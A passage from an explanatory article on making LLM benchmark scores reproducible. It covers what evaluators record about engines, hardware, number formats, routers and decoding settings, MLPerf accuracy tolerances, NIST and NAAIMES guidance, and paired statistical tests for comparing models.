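Of these papers, 6,098 linked to a repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and 3,860 of the repositories (63%) contained a file specifying the software environment. Another 460 were empty, deleted or held only documentation. Among the 2,257 papers without any code, 820 (36%) named the inference engine. The counts add up as follows:

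| What a reader can find | Papers | Share of 9,018 |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a file that specifies the software environment | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code without such a file | 1,778 | 20% |
| No usable code, but the paper names the engine | 1,000 | 11% |
| No usable code and no engine named | 1,717 | 19% |
| A link outside GitHub, which the survey did not inspect | 663 | 7% |

Even the first row overstates how much is reported, because an environment file may list a library without its version and normally leaves out the chip, the batch size and the number format. The engine's name matters because there are many engines. Pape and colleagues counted 200 in January 2026, 44 of which had no recent development.

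Missing records can undermine even a study of reproducibility. Fang and colleagues measured how diffusion language models respond to changes in settings, intending to vary only one factor at a time. Their saved files did not record the number formats for every part of the calculation or the software versions for every run. In three of the experiments, the batch size also changed from 1 to 32 along with the factor under study.

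One of the three studies compared four H100s with four A100s on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. The two scores differed by only about 0.2 points, but 4.6% of the problems switched between pass and fail. The GPUs or the batch size may have caused the switches, but the researchers say they can't tell which.

They then ran a new experiment and recorded everything, including the weights revision, number formats, seeds, question order and exact launch command. Ten launches with the same seed gave identical outputs on both tests. With a complete record, they could reach the second level, at least on their own machines.

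### Fields for self-hosted models, managed services and routers

Evaluators can report only what they can see, so Pape and colleagues recommend different fields for three situations: the evaluator self-hosts the model on their own or rented machines, a managed service runs it for its customers, or a router passes each request to one of several such services. The table combines their list with settings that changed results in the experiments in previous sections, such as batch size and GPU count.

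| | Self-hosted | Managed service | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights file and its revision | Exact identifier, plus any revision or fingerprint that the service returns | The model and provider that handled each request |
| Software | Engine, version and a container or list of exact library versions | Version of the programming interface | Router, version, routing rules, retries and fallbacks |
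| Arithmetic | Chip, number of chips, number formats, batch size, caching, attention kernel | Number format, if the provider publishes it | The same, for each provider |
| Prompt and decoding | Final prompt as tokens, temperature, penalties, length limit, seed | All request settings | All request settings |
| Time | Date of the run | Dates of repeated runs | Date and time of each request |
| Outputs | Every answer and its mark | Every raw response and its mark | Every raw response and its mark |

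Like `FLT_EVAL_METHOD` in C, the record describes the arithmetic without changing it.

Managed services make it hard to report the chip and number format behind a score. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* argues that a hosted model is best understood as one provider's endpoint, whose properties change over time. The details that services disclose about a request often don't identify the chip or number format. According to *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026), OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock both document that a response shows which service tier processed the request, but a tier is only a class of price and speed.

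Pape and colleagues ask providers to return a system fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the system behind the model changes. A fixed random seed can't replace it, because the same seed can produce a different answer after the software changes.

Routers choose which provider handles a request, and many users never see that choice. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, quotes the documentation of OpenRouter, a popular router. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests over several providers, but a caller can name the providers to use or avoid. The study found that providers set different limits on answer length, and it excluded at least one provider for each of twelve models.

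Naming the provider isn't always enough to make results reproducible. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open models label sentences from British party manifestos by ideology. They sent every sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, which used 33 providers, and also ran five model configurations on their own hardware. At temperature zero, their own machines gave the same labels every time. Through the router, depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label in every repeat. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers.

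The 26% sounds worse than it is for a benchmark, because requiring 100 identical labels is a strict test. A sentence whose label changes on average once in 100 requests has a 63% chance of failing it. Two single runs would agree on far more than 26% of the sentences. The comparison with the researchers' own hardware is still useful because it shows that perfect repetition was possible on this task. Higton and colleagues recommend publishing the raw responses along with all available metadata.

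### A sample record

The following invented record describes one run of a self-hosted model, "Model A", on GPQA Diamond with greedy decoding. Every field records something that affects the results or helps someone check them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 139 of 198 correct (70.2%); standard error from the choice of questions, 3.3 points |
| Model | Model A, 8 billion weights, repository revision `3e9a71c` |
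| Test | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions, dataset revision `b20f4d8`, answer options shuffled with seed 0 |
| Date | 2 December 2026 |
| Engine and libraries | vLLM 0.13.0; all other versions fixed in a published container |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 |
| Stored formats | Weights and the output of each kernel in BF16 |
| Internal formats | FP32 totals in matrix products and attention; TF32 switched off; FP32 softmax |
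| Order of operations | Up to 32 requests per batch; standard kernels, so not batch-invariant; prefix caching off; CUDA graphs on |
| Decoding | Greedy; ties go to the first token in the vocabulary; repetition penalty 1.0 (no effect); at most 32,768 tokens |
| Prompt | Model's own template with one start token and no date; token lists published |
| Marking | Script revision `91c05ee` reads the last option letter; two answers hit the length limit and count as wrong |
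| Second configuration | SGLang on one A100, otherwise the same: 137 of 198; six answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right |
| Files | All 396 answers with their marks |

The record separates three causes of score differences that are often conflated. The format entries cover the width of the arithmetic, the batch and caching entries cover the order of operations, and the prompt and decoding entries cover software defaults. A reader who gets 62% can check each entry and find, for instance, that the prompt contains a second start token.

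The second configuration lets the reader see how much results can vary between configurations. Ten marks changed when the engine and the chip changed together, although the score moved by only one point. This comparison can't show which change was responsible.

### Official tolerances and guidance

The industry consortium MLCommons already publishes accuracy tolerances for MLPerf Inference, a benchmark that compares how fast different machines run the same models. Submitters could gain speed by computing less precisely, so each submission must also reach a minimum accuracy.

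| Model and version of MLPerf | Accuracy a submission must reach |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (v5.0) | 99% of the score of an FP16 reference |
| DeepSeek-R1 (v5.1) | 99% of the score of an FP8 reference |
| GPT-OSS 120B (v6.0) | 82.92% on AIME, 74.95% on GPQA Diamond and 84.68% on LiveCodeBench |

MLCommons set the first two thresholds for the "closed" division, in which all submitters must use the same model. The references differ in number format, so the rule requires agreement with a stated baseline rather than the most exact arithmetic available. For GPT-OSS, MLCommons (2026) ran the test several times to find a reliable threshold. Submitters run each AIME question eight times, each GPQA question five times and each LiveCodeBench task three times.

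Whether 99% is a sensible tolerance depends on the size of the test. The DeepSeek-R1 test has at least 4,388 questions. At a score of 80%, the allowed loss is 0.8 points, or 35 questions, while chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points. On a single pass through GPQA Diamond at 75%, the rule would allow a loss of only 1.5 questions. In the engine comparisons, switching off one cache moved the score by up to seven questions. An evaluator who applies the 99% rule to a small test will reject many faithful reruns. MLPerf's thresholds also have no upper limit, which suits a speed contest. Someone checking a published score should investigate a result that is too high as readily as one that is too low.

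For GPT-OSS, MLPerf submitters measure speed and accuracy on different questions, so they could use a faster configuration for the speed test and a more accurate one for the accuracy test. To prevent this, a compliance test checks GPQA accuracy in the mode that produced the speed figures. A second test requires the average answer length to stay within 10% of the reference's.

Within these limits, submitters choose their own arithmetic. For v6.0, AMD ran Llama 2 70B and GPT-OSS 120B in a 4-bit format and a video model in BF16. AMD's instructions for reproducing the results list the format, the chip and the number of chips for each entry, which is more than many research papers provide.

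Government guidance is newer and more general. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments until the end of March. The announcement says that consistent practices for reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), builds on that draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, the code revision and all relevant settings. It also warns that outputs vary at temperature zero, for example because the provider batches requests. The list of items to record does not include the chip or the batch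 size. An evaluator could report both under a separate request to document "any known serving details", but could also follow the list exactly and leave them out.

NAAIMES is more specific about degraded serving. It lists engine bugs, wrong prompt templates and narrower number formats as causes, and recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. It suggests doing this on a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. With five questions, each one is worth 20 points, so the check would catch a template that produces gibberish but would probably miss the repetition penalty and extra start token that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by ten points on Ollama.

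### Sampling error and paired comparisons

The main objection to this record-keeping is that numerical drift is too small to matter. A score of 70% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and most of the purely numerical shifts in the engine comparisons were smaller.

The objection is right when a score is taken as a measure of a model's skill at graduate-level science in general, because the choice of questions is then the largest source of error. The squares of independent errors add, so a drift of one point raises the standard error only from 3.3 to 3.4.

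NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a second document called AI 800-3, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. Accuracy on these 198 questions, for example, is different from accuracy on all questions of the same kind. A rerun on the same 198 questions draws no new sample of questions, so if the second score is five points lower, the cause must be the configuration, the random draws or the marking.

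Comparisons between models also escape much of the sampling error. If two models take the same test, a batch of hard questions lowers both scores. Only the split questions, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, affect the difference. Let b be the number that only model A gets right, c the number that only model B gets right, and N the number of questions. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to A's lead, so the lead is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

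√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

Treating the two models' scores as unrelated gives a much larger error if the models mostly succeed on the same questions. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each question because it makes paired tests possible. These tests use b and c, the numbers of questions that only the first model or only the second answered correctly, which can't be recovered from two percentages.

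### Two models three questions apart

Suppose Model A gets 139 of 198 questions right (70.2%) and Model B gets 136 (68.7%), so A leads by 1.5 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the lead would be 4.6 points, and the lead would be very weak evidence that A is the better model.

A reader who has the marks for each question can better judge a lead between two models. The last column below gives the probability that either model would lead by three or more questions if both were equally likely to win each question on which their marks differ.

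| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the lead | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 points | 0.25 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.8 points | 0.58 |
| 20 | 17 | 3.1 points | 0.74 |

Pairing cuts the standard error by up to four fifths, but a three-question lead on this test, with a single run of each model, still can't get below the customary 5% threshold. Even if A wins all the split questions, one model or the other would win all three by chance one time in four. To get below 5%, A would have to win at least six split questions and lose none.

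Numerical drift can also reverse A's lead. Suppose that moving to another engine changes the mark on ten questions (5% of the test) for each model, and that gains and losses are equally likely. A would then fall behind in about one case in four. In the engine comparison, LMDeploy reversed the order of two models on this same test.

With a larger gap, both pairing and the configuration matter more. Suppose that B gets only 130 right, with 11 questions that only A gets right and 2 that only B gets right. Without pairing, the nine-question lead is about one standard error. With pairing, the probability of such a lead by chance is 0.02, and most researchers would report that A is better. Now suppose that on another engine A misses two of its 11 and B gets two questions right that both had missed. The split becomes 9 to 4, so changing four of the 396 marks raises the probability to 0.27, and the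 lead is no longer significant.

For the two models that are three questions apart, the report should state that the test doesn't separate them, give the counts of split questions, and confirm that both models ran on the same engine with the same settings. If B's score comes from another paper that doesn't name the engine, Pape and colleagues advise running B again.

### Repeated runs and exact runs

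Repeating the test looks like a way around the configuration, but it works only for part of the variation. Suppose that each configuration shifts the score by its own fixed amount, with standard deviation σ_c between configurations, and that each run adds independent noise with standard deviation σ_e. The average over K configurations with R runs each has variance

σ_c²/K + σ_e²/(K × R).

More runs on one configuration shrink only the second term. Take 2 points for both standard deviations and a budget of 12 runs:

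| Plan | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 12 runs on one configuration | 2.1 points |
| 3 runs on each of 4 configurations | 1.2 points |

An evaluator who uses all 12 runs on one configuration sees a spread of about 2 points. Dividing by √12 gives a reported error of 0.6, less than a third of the true error. On Ollama, where most scores were the same for every seed, the reported error would usually be zero. Pape and colleagues therefore want variation within an engine reported separately from differences between engines. They suggest that, where possible, leaderboards run each model on both a reference implementation and a fast engine and publish the difference.

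The formula treats configurations as random draws, but some configurations contain mistakes, such as a doubled start token, that should not be averaged over. An evaluator should correct these mistakes first, then use several configurations to measure the remaining drift. In AI 800-3, NIST uses related statistical models to split the variation in benchmark results into components, and tests them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

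A fully deterministic run establishes the score for one configuration, including its seed, but doesn't show how much the score varies across seeds. Some researchers nevertheless argue that one such run is enough to settle the score. Fang and colleagues got exactly the same answers to PIQA from ten launches with one seed. When they changed only the seed, two runs gave different answers to 12% of the questions on average, and the score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

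Greedy decoding removes the dependence on a seed, but the score can still be unrepresentative, as the distilled Qwen model's repeatable FP32 score on AIME'24 showed. Determinism helps auditors and engineers check whether anything has changed. Readers who want to know how well a model performs also need results from several sampled answers per question.

### Cost and secrecy

NAAIMES leaves open which of its recommendations evaluators with little money should follow first. The measured effects suggest starting with the final token lists and decoding settings, because hidden defaults in the prompt and decoding moved scores by ten points or more. The engine and its version come next, followed by the number formats, the chip and the batch size. Reporting all of these takes a few lines of text. The complete answers also take little storage. At roughly four characters per token, 198 answers of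 32,768 tokens fill at most 26 megabytes. The main expense is running a second configuration, which a small evaluator can limit to comparisons close enough for the ranking to change.

Companies may also refuse to describe their hardware to competitors. A fingerprint largely avoids this problem, because users can see from it that a system has changed without learning how. If a hosted model has no fingerprint, evaluators can still repeat important tests on several dates and publish the dates with the scores.

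Safety test scores should be reported with the same records. Pape and colleagues gave the distilled Qwen model prompts designed to make it produce harmful text. Its vulnerability rate varied by 8.9 points between inference engines, so a safety score from a developer's own engine may not hold for a customer who runs the same weights on a different engine.
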